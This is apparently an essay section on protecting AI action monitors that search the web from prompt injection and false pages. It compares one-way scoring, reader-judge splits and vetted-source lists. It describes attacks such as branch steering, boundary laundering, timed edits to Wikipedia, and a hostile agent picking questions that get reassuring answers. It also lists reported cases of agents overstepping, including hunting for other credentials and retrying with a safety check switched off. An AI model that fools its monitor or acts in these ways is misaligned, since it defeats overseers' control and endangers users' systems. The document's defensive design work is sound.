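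People could also check a random sample of approvals. Checking 2% gives them a 2% chance of seeing any one wrong approval and about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of fifty, so sampling can expose a repeated attack but will usually miss a single one. Checking every approval that relied on a web page would work better, if there are few enough for reviewers to stay attentive. OpenAI targets its checks similarly. When its security software flags unusual behaviour, an AI system examines the Codex logs and reports to the security team. Such reviews help people understand an incident and prevent the next one, but they usually come after the action has happened.

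A delay before irreversible actions gives people time to discover the deception. A false page about a library might last a week before someone reports it, so a team that waits two weeks would avoid many such attacks. But waiting is a poor choice when the old library has a security hole that attackers are already using.

### Lookups that may only raise suspicion

A stricter rule would let the monitor search freely but prevent anything it finds from making an action look safer. The monitor first scores the action for risk from 0 to 100 without outside text. Call this score s₀. A separate run of the same model then searches the web and gives a second score, s₁. Ordinary software, which no web page can persuade, takes the higher score and blocks the action if it reaches a threshold t:

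block if max(s₀, s₁) ≥ t

The higher score can't fall below s₀, whatever a page contains. A page therefore can't cause the monitor to approve an action it would have blocked without searching, so the miss rate can't rise above that of the same monitor offline. The rule would be easy to add to a reviewer like the original one in *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, which already scored risk out of 100 and approved only actions that scored below 80.

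Suppose t is 80 and the coding agent proposes to replace the withdrawn library with its alleged successor. A lenient monitor believes the agent and gives the change an s₀ of 60. The search then finds the maintainers' genuine notice, which names no replacement. The monitor therefore gives an s₁ of 85, and the software blocks a change it would otherwise have allowed. If the monitor instead believes the false page that calls the successor official, s₁ might be only 30. The software then uses the higher score, 60, and allows the change as it would have without a search, so the attacker gains nothing beyond making the search useless.

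If a stricter monitor gives the unfamiliar package an s₀ of 85, nothing the monitor finds can release the change, even if the successor is genuine and the maintainers recommend it on their own website. But confirming a genuine successor was one of the main reasons for letting the monitor search.

To see what this costs, let a be the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks without searching, r the share of those false alarms that a search could clear, and b the share of the other harmless actions that a search wrongly makes suspicious. The false-alarm rates are then:

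- with free reading, a(1 − r) + (1 − a)b
- with the rule, a + (1 − a)b

The difference is ar, the false alarms that a search could have cleared but that remain under the rule. This may be small in everyday coding. Auto-review's reviewer isn't offline, but if its 0.9% figure is a reasonable estimate of a, the rule would keep at most six or seven unnecessary blocks per 720 reviews.

The problem could be much worse for package updates, because many depend on events after the monitor's knowledge cutoff. As an invented example, suppose 300 harmless updates arrive in one night, with a at 40%, r at 90% and b at 1%. About 122 would wait for a person in the morning under the rule, compared with about 14 under free reading.

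The rule also gives attackers a way to cause false alarms. Someone who knows how to exploit the old library could publish a false warning about its genuine replacement. The monitor would block the update, leaving the vulnerable version in use.

Overseers could reduce the rule's drawbacks by applying it only to actions they can't undo. For example, they could let the monitor use search results to clear a change to a web page's layout, because restoring the old layout is easy. Installing a package is harder to classify, because a team can uninstall it the next day, but malicious code may already have copied the project's passwords. The rule should therefore cover the library replacement unless the team first installs the package somewhere that contains no secrets.

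## The view that looking up facts should be separated from judging

To check the library replacement, a monitor needs two facts: whether the maintainers withdrew the old library, and whether they named the proposed package as its successor. Each can be stated in one word, but the web pages that contain them may also contain commands or a persuasive false story. Some people would therefore show the pages only to a reader and pass its short answers to a judge, which decides whether to approve the action.

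The argument for this design is that a monitor needs facts, not whole web pages. A judge that receives short answers can still learn about recent events, which an offline monitor cannot. An outsider can influence the judge through search only by changing the answers to questions the judge chose. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so it also holds against new kinds of attack.

Researchers developed the idea to protect assistants that read email and web pages, so most of the evidence comes from agents, not monitors.

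### The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, such as one that sends email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the controller stores the email as $VAR1, has the quarantined model summarise it, and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model sees only these names, so it can tell the controller to display $VAR2 without reading the summary.

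A divided monitor depends on the one exception Willison allowed. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its reply is one of them and then show the reply to the privileged model.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in the pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to look up the address and send the document there. But a planted instruction in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed.

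Their remedy was a system called CaMeL, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model first writes the whole plan as a short program, using only the user's request. Neither model has read anything untrusted at this point, so no planted instruction can add a step. A special interpreter then runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever the program needs a value from untrusted text.

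The interpreter also tracks where each value came from. Bob's address came from the untrusted notes, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted. Before sending the document, the interpreter applies a prewritten policy, such as one that allows documents to go only to known addresses. If the address fails the test, the interpreter can ask the user. The User Alignment Critic in Chrome draws on both CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern.

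Because the plan is a program, software can also inspect it before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates each plan into a map of every path it could take and checks the map against rules. One rule is that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without the incident response team's approval. If any path breaks the rule, the checker rejects the plan and returns that path so the model can repair the plan.

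### What a fixed plan costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, banking, chat and travel tasks, into which testers can plant attacks. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of these tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL's released code, using an adapter to connect it to the benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The adapter may explain part of the gap. CaMeL's planner has to write the code that processes a tool's output before anyone has seen that output, so CaMeL's performance depends heavily on how well the tools are documented.

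Stronger models seem to lose less performance with CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The loss in performance also depends on how predictable the task is. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner had to prepare for every screen that might appear, so its plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

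A monitor would probably lose less, because its work is simpler. It asks a few questions and gives a verdict. But the judge still needs some information from the untrusted pages, and the designer has to decide how much. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data-independent if the same steps and the same response solve it whatever the data contain. Forwarding the latest email to a colleague is an example. Judging the library replacement is data-dependent, because the right verdict depends on what the maintainers announced.

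Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the planner query a quarantined model whose replies must fit a set format. The format becomes part of the reply's security label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer but block free text. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o1 model, it also completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies. When the researchers turned off the policy checks, some attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES.

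### A reader and a judge

A monitor built on these ideas could work as follows:

1. The judge reads the user's request and the proposed action, then writes a question, such as whether the maintainers of the old library have named this package as its replacement. Nobody has searched for anything yet.
2. Ordinary software runs the search and collects the pages.
3. A reader receives the question and a page. It has no tools and no memory of other questions, and it must return one of three values: supported, contradicted or not found.
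4. The software checks the reply. If it is anything other than one of the three values, the software replaces it with "not found".
5. The judge receives the question and the value. It then asks another question or gives its verdict.

*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, uses a similar reader. Its quarantined model has no tools and no memory of the plan, and must reply in a format that the software enforces. If the material doesn't contain an answer, the model returns an explicit failure value where the format provides one. A monitor's reader also needs this option, or it would have to guess whenever a page has no information about the question.

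A hijacked reader can at worst return the wrong value, because it has no tools to install the package, send private data to anyone or open another page.

The software must also keep page titles and web addresses away from the judge, because strangers write those too. If the judge could see the search results to choose which page to open, an attacker could put an argument in a title.

### Counting what can get through

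The offline monitor's verdict V(u, a) depends on a request u and an action a. The divided monitor's verdict V(u, a, v₁, …, vₘ) also depends on the reader's answers v₁, …, vₘ to m lookups. A web page can change this verdict through the search only by changing one of these answers.

If A is the set of permitted answers and |A| is the number of them, outside text can select among at most

|A|ᵐ

cases. To see why, hold the request, the action and any random choices inside the judge fixed. The judge's first question is then fixed too. Its second question can depend only on the first answer, its third only on the first two, and so on. The sequence of answers therefore determines everything the judge learns from the search. Three answers and five lookups allow 3⁵ = 243 sequences, or about 7.9 bits of information. Two letters picked at random from the alphabet carry more than that, so there is no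 room for an argument or a command.

The count has to include everything the judge can observe. If the judge could see an error when a lookup failed, the error would be a fourth answer, and the number of sequences would rise to 4⁵ = 1,024. Returning "not found" for every failed lookup keeps the number of possible answers at three.

Because there are only 243 sequences, overseers can also run the judge on all of them for any request and action, without using the web, and see which ones lead to approval. They might find, for instance, that the judge approves an unknown package after a single "supported". A monitor that reads web pages directly can't be tested exhaustively, because there are too many pages it might read.

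*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee for agents like CaMeL: changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value that the system labels as trusted. The verdict of a monitor that searches the web is supposed to depend on what the pages contain, so it can't have this guarantee, and the monitor's designers can only keep the pages' influence small.

How small depends on the format of the answer:

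| What the reader may return | Values per lookup | Sequences after five lookups | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 32 | 5 |
| Supported, contradicted or not found | 3 | 243 | 7.9 |
| A date in the past year | 365 | about 6 trillion | 43 |
| A summary of 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | 10¹⁵⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁰ | about 2,500 |

A date conveys far more than a yes or no but still can't express a command. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle in a system where a quarantined model can send a privileged one only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the designer has vetted. In the paper's tests with agents for shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs, no planted instruction succeeded. The system also keeps lists of values short, because a long enough list of numbers could spell out a sentence.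 A single number needs a size limit for the same reason.

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, apply a looser version of the idea to tool results. Before each tool call, the model states what data it expects, including the format and limits, such as a number between 0 and 120 for an age. A model then extracts only the data that fit. Combined with a second check for long passages, this kept the average success rate of attacks below 1% with three open models on AgentDojo. However, the attacks followed well-known templates, and nobody adapted them to this defence.

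The second check shows the passage to the model to see whether it triggers a tool call. A false statement about a library doesn't trigger one, so it would pass the check.

### Why summaries reopen the channel

A short summary written by the reader keeps details that a single value loses, but even 50 words leave plenty of room for a planted command. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, includes a dual-LLM defence that uses such summaries. Its quarantined model summarises every tool result and is told to ignore any instructions in it, and the privileged model receives only the summary. If the quarantined model repeats a planted instruction, the instruction reaches the model that can act on it. Willison warned in 2023 against passing one model's text to another for this reason.

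Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this can happen even when CaMeL protects every agent. They asked three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The database of applicants contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted as it passes from one agent to another.

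They then built a version that sends instructions and data through separate channels. In an adaptation of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The improvement from 0.2% to zero came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute this partly to the benchmark and warn against reading it as general robustness.

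A summary can mislead the judge even without an attacker. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built a monitor that divided the work this way. A reader summarised the record of an agent's session, including the untrusted parts, and a judge gave the verdict. They wanted the monitor to flag no more than 10% of harmless sessions. In the part of the benchmark where users split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, the monitor gave about a quarter of the harmless sessions the highest possible suspicion score, so no threshold could meet the limit. In a follow-up test, they traced most of the problem to the reader's summary, which had primed the judge to see harm.

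Pramod and colleagues also tested a monitor in which one role quotes relevant passages and the other scores them, and it did stay within the limit. Quoting avoids the reader's slant but would pass an attacker's words to the judge unchanged. Fixed answers should avoid both problems, though the researchers didn't test them. Neither monitor searched the web.

### One wrong answer can still flip the verdict

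Searching is useful only if at least one possible answer would change the verdict, so an attacker who controls that answer controls the verdict. Limiting the channel to 7.9 bits prevents the attacker from using a page to argue with the judge, but one bit is enough to choose between "approve" and "block".

The reader is exposed to everything on the page. A planted instruction might tell it to return "supported", or a false claim might convince it that "supported" is correct, and models do sometimes accept false pages. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes from a formal analysis that the dual-LLM pattern stops injected tool calls, because the quarantined model can't make any, but doesn't stop injected content in a value that the plan later uses. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading content from their threat model. Their shopping agent has the quarantined model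 score how strongly each customer review supports a product, and a glowing fake review would presumably still score highly.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a system much like the divided monitor. Their planner writes conditions in advance, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. A quarantined model checks each condition against the screen and returns true or false, which selects a branch of the plan. The researchers could not add a step to the plan, but they could make the quarantined model return the wrong answer, an attack they call branch steering. The agent then took a legitimate branch at the wrong moment and ended up on a malicious site.

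They also tried two safeguards. One compared the screen with the page's underlying code, and the other used a second model to check what the first had seen. They designed an attack against each, which showed that a page's author can influence the code as well as what appears on the screen, and that a deceived model's output can look plausible to the model checking it. Using a second model to check the same page is therefore weak protection.

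Even so, the attacker's task is harder than it would be against a monitor that reads search results freely. Claims that another reviewer has cleared the package, or that company policy has changed, never reach the judge. If the judge is concerned because the installation command requests administrator rights, nothing on a web page can remove that concern. Overseers could go further and adopt the one-way rule described earlier, under which "contradicted" can block an action but "supported" can never release one, though this has the drawback already noted.

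### Who writes the question

A fixed answer can still mislead the judge if the question is poorly chosen. For example, if the judge asks whether the package is "the recommended successor" to the old library, "supported" could be an honest answer based on a page where the package's own publisher recommends it. It would be safer to ask whether the old library's maintainers recommend the package, because the publisher's opinion wouldn't answer that question.

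The supervised agent shouldn't write the question, because a hostile agent would pick one with a reassuring answer. It might ask the monitor to confirm that the old library is no longer available, which is true, without asking who publishes the new one. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI judge that would have this weakness if someone used it on a hostile agent. The judge compares two written answers to the same request. It breaks each answer into single factual claims, checks every claim by web search as a separate step, and gives the results to a model that makes the final choice. Whoever writes an answer therefore also decides what the judge looks up about it.

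The judge in the divided monitor writes the question after reading the agent's request, so the agent still supplies the package's name and may influence what the judge thinks is in doubt. For common actions, overseers could write the questions themselves and leave a blank for the name. For every new package, the monitor might ask who publishes it, whether that publisher also maintained the old library, and whether anyone has reported malicious code in it. Overseers should also set the list of permitted answers. If the agent could add to the list, it could send the judge a sentence disguised as one of the options.

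Standard questions also reduce a weakness of the design, which is that the judge receives only answers to the questions it sends. A page might contain both confirmation of the withdrawal and a warning that the supposed successor steals passwords. A reader asked only about the withdrawal would return "supported", and the warning would not reach the judge. However, attackers can prepare for predictable questions. Foerster and colleagues, for example, exploited their planner's routine check for cookie banners.

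### Reading pages separately and taking a vote

A monitor could partly protect against wrong answers by consulting several pages, with a fresh reader for each. Software would count the answers and give the judge the most common one. RobustRAG, a 2024 defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved text, introduced this approach of isolating the pages and then combining the results. Willison describes a similar arrangement, the map-reduce pattern, for an agent that has to find this month's invoices. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is relevant, so an instruction planted in one file can't affect how the system reads the others.

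Isolation makes it possible to calculate how many hostile pages the vote can survive. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer, n₂ the number for the runner-up, and c the number of retrieved pages that an attacker controls. Each hostile page can take at most one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. The leading answer is therefore safe if

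n₁ − n₂ > 2c

Suppose ten pages would split 7 to 3 without an attack. An attacker who controls one page can reduce the lead to 6 to 4, which doesn't change the winner. With two pages the attacker can force a tie, and with three can reverse the result. The monitor receives only the final count, so it has to infer what the count might have been without an attack. If the final count is 7 to 3 and the monitor allows for two hostile pages, the original count might have been 5 to 5, so the software should report "not found".

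The monitor also has no access to the true value of c. Its overseers have to assume a value, and the guarantee fails if that value is too low. Even when the guarantee holds, it means only that the attacker didn't change the winner. The winner may still be wrong, because the honest pages may all be mistaken or the reader may have misunderstood them.

Copying is a more serious problem, because the formula counts pages, not independent sources. If eight news sites reprint one false press release, the attacker has written only one text, but c is eight. Software could count near-identical pages as one, though it would probably miss reworded copies. Cui and Liu (2026) caution in *Needle-in-RAG* that such defences may weaken when false material is plentiful or strategically written.

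Reading pages in isolation has drawbacks even without an attacker. A reader that sees only one page can't detect that it contradicts another, or combine a date from one page with a name from a second. If one page is forged, a person comparing the pages side by side might spot the forgery immediately.

People can still make that comparison if the software keeps the pages and passages behind each answer where a human reviewer can read them but the judge can't. After a mistake, Cui and Liu's own method would help find the passage that produced the wrong answer, by masking suspicious passages in the stored text and running the system again.

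### The library case

The judge sends a query to check whether the old library's maintainers have withdrawn it and whether they have named the proposed package as its replacement. The search returns the same three pages as before: the genuine notice, the page with the planted instruction and the page with the false claim.

On the second question, the genuine notice yields "not found", because it names no replacement, and the false page yields "supported". The planted instruction on the remaining page is to approve the switch, which isn't one of the reader's three answers, but the reader might mistakenly return "supported" as the nearest equivalent. "Supported" would then outnumber "not found" 2 to 1, and a judge that followed a simple majority would approve the package.

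The margin rule prevents this. A single hostile page could overturn a one-vote lead, so the software reports "not found" and the judge holds the change. If all three pages had agreed, the answer would have been safe against one hostile page but not two. The software will often report "not found" for recent events that few people have written about, and the divided monitor then does no better than an offline one.

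Separating lookup from judging works better when a change is widely reported. Suppose the maintainers of a popular library really do name a successor, and eight of ten pages confirm it while two don't mention it. The margin is six, so two hostile pages can't change the result, and the judge can approve the change overnight without reading any of the pages.

The vote gives the maintainers' notice the same weight as a stranger's blog post, even though the maintainers are the authority on this question. If the software could reliably identify the maintainers' website, it could check only that site.

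## The view that the monitor should read only vetted sources

The maintainers' own website is the best place to learn whether they have withdrawn a library, and a stranger can't easily publish there. Some people would therefore limit the monitor to sources that its overseers have vetted and listed in advance.

Supporters of this view argue that most attacks on a model that searches the web depend on anyone being able to publish a page. Registering a web address costs a few dollars, and the owner can then fill the site with planted instructions or false stories. If ordinary software drops every page from an unlisted site, an attacker has to get text onto one of perhaps fifty sites whose owners are trying to prevent that. The monitor can still read the listed pages in full, so it may detect a warning that the judge in a divided monitor would miss because none of its questions covered it.

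The security firm Zenity takes a similar position on agents in general. Zenity Labs' *Sure, Let AI Browse the Internet* first recommends limiting which sites an agent can search. As alternatives, it suggests having a trusted third party read the site and report the key information, or removing browsing altogether.

Vetting lowers q, the share of lookups in which someone has tampered with the results. It also lowers g, the harm that a lookup with untampered results prevents, because the monitor will sometimes find nothing on the vetted sites.

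### Lists of allowed domains

Commercial search tools already support lists of vetted sources. OpenAI's tool accepts up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones. The documentation's example, for a question about a diabetes drug, allows PubMed, a register of clinical trials, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies. It blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The tool can also return every web address the model consulted, which lets overseers check whether the filter worked.

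Anthropic's search tool accepts an allow list or a block list, but not both in one request. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for example.com also admits docs.example.com and every other subdomain. A search entry can include a path, so example.com/blog admits only the blog. The tool that fetches whole pages matches only the domain, and an entry with a path matches nothing there.

These details matter because unrelated people often publish on the same domain. GitHub.com, for example, hosts millions of software projects. Overseers who want the monitor to read one library's project page can limit Anthropic's search to that path, but to let the monitor fetch the full page, they must admit all of GitHub, where an attacker can also open an account.

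Block lists give much weaker protection than allow lists, since an attacker can always register a domain that isn't blocked yet. They may also fail to exclude the domains they list. In a forum post, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reports that blocked domains still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests of OpenAI's web search tool. The report is unconfirmed and doesn't concern allow lists.

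### Snapshots, databases and signatures

Overseers can also keep the text from changing by giving the monitor a snapshot, which is a copy of chosen pages saved on a known date. Later edits to the live site don't alter the snapshot. OpenAI's search tool can run from stored results, as Codex's searches do at OpenAI, but these come from a general index rather than from pages the overseers have examined.

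In a curated database, the curators check or complete each entry, usually in a standard format that software can search.

A digital signature ties a document to whoever holds a particular secret key. The publisher's software computes the signature from that key and the exact text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing a single character makes the check fail. If the maintainers signed their notice with the key they already use for new versions of the library, the monitor's software could confirm that the holder of that key had signed the notice, wherever it found the notice. The signature stays valid even after the maintainers change their minds, so the signed text also needs a date.

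### Chrome's origin sets

A fixed list of vetted sources suits a monitor that searches for information on the same few subjects, but a browser agent may need different sites for every task. Google's design for Chrome therefore builds the list as the agent works. Each entry is an origin, which is roughly one website's address.

Parker describes two sets of origins for each session. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable ones. The planning model can add a new origin only if a gating function approves it as relevant to the user's task. Chrome can then enforce these limits by never sending the model content from any other origin, including adverts and other frames that an unlisted site supplies to a listed page.

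Like the User Alignment Critic, the gate receives no untrusted web content, so the text on a page cannot influence whether the gate admits it. But the gate checks only whether a site is relevant, not whether it is reliable, and a fraudulent T-shirt shop is relevant to a user who wants a T-shirt. A monitor's gate would need a stricter test, such as whether the site belongs to the library's maintainers.

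In December 2025, Parker wrote that Google had first implemented a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable set. It had yet to add the separate read-only set, the part most useful to a monitor.

### What vetting establishes

Vetting can establish where a text came from, but not that it is true, and often not even that the site's owner wrote it.

| Form of vetting | What software can confirm | What remains open |
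|---|---|---|
| Allowed domain | The text came from that domain | Who wrote it, and whether it is true |
| Snapshot | The text hasn't changed since the saved date | Whether it was already false, and what has happened since |
| Curated database | The database contains this entry | Whether the entry is correct, complete and current |
| Signed document | Someone with the publisher's key signed this exact text | Whether it is true, and whether someone stole the key |

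Even a true document can mislead by what it leaves out, and a monitor may trust a listed source more than it deserves.

Visitors write much of the text on reputable sites. Parker names user reviews as one route for planted instructions, and Google prioritizes adverts and user-written social media posts in its testing. Chrome's readable set can remove an advert from another origin, but not a hostile review that a shop's own server supplies.

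Attackers can also take over a publisher's account. Someone with a maintainer's password could post a false notice on the genuine website, and the monitor would read it because the site is on the list. A signature helps if the password doesn't also give access to the signing key.

Finally, a page's content or owner can change after the overseers have examined it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). Developers were training image models on images from published lists of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired and were for sale. A buyer could have served new images from addresses still on the lists. Overseers can guard against such changes by storing a fingerprint of each approved page and rejecting any version that doesn't match, but the monitor would then also reject a page whenever its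 maintainers add news.

### Wikipedia as a vetted source

Wikipedia shows how hard these gaps are to close, because strangers write it and volunteers correct it after publication. Given the early attacks that OpenAI describes, an overseer who puts Wikipedia on the vetted list is relying on its editors to remove planted instructions before the monitor reads them.

Wikipedia editors often repair damage quickly. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, estimated that editors repaired 42% of damage almost immediately, before it was likely to affect any reader. The figure is old, and much of the damage was obvious nonsense. A plausible false sentence about a little-known library would probably last longer.

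The average lifetime of a false edit is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can choose when the monitor reads the article. Suppose someone falsifies an article once a year and editors correct it after an hour. A monitor that reads the article at a random time has about a 1 in 8,760 chance of seeing the false version. But the supervised agent decides when to request an action, and so roughly when the monitor searches. A hostile agent with web access could edit the article and submit its request a minute later.

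Reading from a snapshot stops an attacker from editing a page just before the monitor reads it, but the attacker can instead edit the page just before the snapshot is taken. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Wikipedia produced its downloadable copies on a published schedule and worked through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore estimate when a given article would be copied and edit it just beforehand. Editors might correct the live article within minutes, but the snapshot would keep the false version. The researchers estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles.

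The overseers could copy articles in a random order, or accept only versions that have stood unchanged for some time. A two-day minimum would give editors a chance to catch a bad edit, but it would also delay genuine news by at least that long.

### The delay that vetting imposes

A monitor needs lookups most for recent events, which curators have had the least time to check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a reference on publicly known security flaws in software. The NVD is an example of how long this checking can be delayed.

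Each flaw first receives an identifier and a record from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. The NVD copies new records within about an hour. Its analysts then add details, including a severity score and a structured list of affected products and versions. The delay arises in this step, which they call enrichment.

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the backlog to February 2024, when a contract for the analysts' work lapsed. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June 2024, and NIST promised to clear them by the end of September. That would have required processing about 6,200 a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. By the end of 2025, more than 27,000 were waiting.

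Analysts were also late on urgent cases. The Inspector General's staff examined 226 flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and judged that analysts should have enriched each within one weekday. The analysts took longer for 34% of them.

The database fell behind even though its staff worked faster. NIST (2026) reports that the staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. NIST's Harold Booth said in a talk that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST now prioritizes records that meet certain criteria, and it has moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

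The size of the new category is hard to interpret. In *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability*, Jericho (2026), a critic who works on a rival database, counted 123,755 records in it on 15 April and 46,788 on 7 May, and asked where the other 76,967 had gone. NIST's announcement may explain part of the fall. The agency planned to move a large group of older records, which had been modified after analysts enriched them, into a different category in batches. Most of the fall came in drops of nearly 20,000 at a time, which fits that plan. Even the lower number includes both flaws outside the NVD's scope and flaws it lacks the resources to analyse, because the NVD gives both the same label.

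The number of reported flaws is still growing. The Inspector General expected more than 60,000 new ones in 2026, but the total had passed 100,000 by November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). In September the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which sponsors the CVE programme, published a framework for better records. The framework sets no targets or deadlines (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

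There can also be a delay before a record exists. In IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), Eylam Milner, whose company assigns CVE identifiers, says that some flaws get an identifier almost immediately and others only after weeks or months.

These delays could mislead a monitor even without an attacker. Suppose its software queries the database for known flaws in version 2.1 of a package. If nobody has filled in the affected versions, the query may return nothing even though the record arrived a week ago, and the monitor may take the empty result as evidence that the package is safe. The software should treat missing information as "unknown", but if it then blocks every unknown package, the monitor loses much of the lookup's intended benefit.

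### The library case

The NVD analyses flaws one at a time, so new records must wait for analysis. With a list of allowed domains, the overseers vet a publisher once and then accept whatever it posts. The monitor can therefore read new information immediately, including anything an intruder posts from the publisher's account.

In the library case, if the maintainers' website was on the list before last week, the monitor can read their notice as soon as it appears. In the notice, they withdraw the library and name no replacement, so the monitor holds the change. It never sees the false page about the successor if that page is on an unlisted site. It might still read the page with the planted instruction, for example if that page is a discussion thread on a domain the overseers listed for its technical documentation.

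If the website wasn't on the list, the monitor is no better informed than an offline one. This could happen often, because a large program may depend on several hundred libraries, many with their own websites, and OpenAI's tool accepts at most 100 allowed domains. The vulnerability database wouldn't help either, because withdrawing a library isn't a security flaw. Even if the maintainers withdrew it because of a flaw, the database's record might not yet identify the affected versions.

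Ordinary software could build a short list of sources for each review instead of keeping a huge permanent one. The registry that the project installed the old library from usually records the library's official website. The software could admit that site for this review alone, much as Chrome's gate admits sites for one task. It should take the address from a record of the old library that predates the agent's request. If it used the successor's record, an attacker who published the successor could choose what the monitor reads.

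### Who chooses the sources, and what happens when they disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic leave the choice of search domains to the developer. Anthropic's Claude Science product has a built-in list of domains that code running in it may contact. By default, members can add others on their own computers, but an organisation can manage the list for everyone. That list controls network access rather than search, but a monitor's overseers must also decide who can edit its list of sources. A central team will be slow to add a software library's website, while a programmer waiting for an update can add it in seconds but has a reason not to check it closely. The supervised agent should have no access to the list, since it could otherwise add a site that supports its request.

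Reputable sources may also disagree. To test how far severity scores depend on the scorer, the Office of Inspector General had two of its cybersecurity specialists independently assess each of 69 flaws under the same published standard. Their assessments matched exactly for only 8 flaws (12%). NIST replied that its own analysts train for several months and double-check every score. Still, the test shows that competent people can disagree in good faith. In *VDB Woes*, Jericho (2026) also counts conflicting information among the most common problems with vulnerability databases.

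Using a single source would hide these disagreements. Since April, NIST has not routinely added its own severity score when the submitting organisation has already provided one. NIST officials had told the Inspector General that submitters' scores may be biased, but offered no evidence. A monitor that reads only the submitter's score would have no other score to compare it with.

Like the one-way rule, an instruction to follow the more cautious source would let a single hostile site block a legitimate update. It is usually better to decide in advance which source has authority over which question. The maintainers are the authority on whether they still support their library, and the registry is the authority on which account published a package. If the maintainers' website announces a withdrawal while their registry account continues to release new versions, someone else may control the website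 or the account. The monitor should hold the change and ask a person to contact the maintainers by another route.

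## How much does a monitor gain by looking things up?

Keeping outside text away from a monitor is practical only if the monitor judges nearly as well without it. How much worse it judges depends on what overseers ask it to decide. The monitors that companies have put into products mostly judge what the user wanted, and a web page rarely helps with that.

### Questions of authorisation and questions of fact

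A monitor can usually tell from the conversation whether the user authorised an action, because the evidence is what the user wrote. For a question of fact, such as whether the maintainers withdrew a library last week, the conversation contains at most the agent's own claim, which is what the monitor is supposed to check.

Auto mode mostly asks about authorisation. Anthropic illustrates it with five incidents adapted from its internal log:

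- Asked to clean up old branches of a project, an agent tried to delete remote branches, though the user may have meant only local ones.
- After a login failed, an agent searched the computer for other credentials.
- Asked to cancel "my job", an agent picked the job with the most similar name.
- An agent tried to post a script to an outside website so that it could share it.
- When a safety check failed, an agent tried again with the check switched off.

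Judging these cases requires information about what the user permitted and what the command would do. None of them depends on recent news. Anthropic's remark that its classifier "rarely needs" tool results and its finding that more context made the classifier worse are both believable for such cases. Chrome's critic also checks whether a step serves the user's goal. So the success of either design is weak evidence about how an offline monitor would handle questions of fact.

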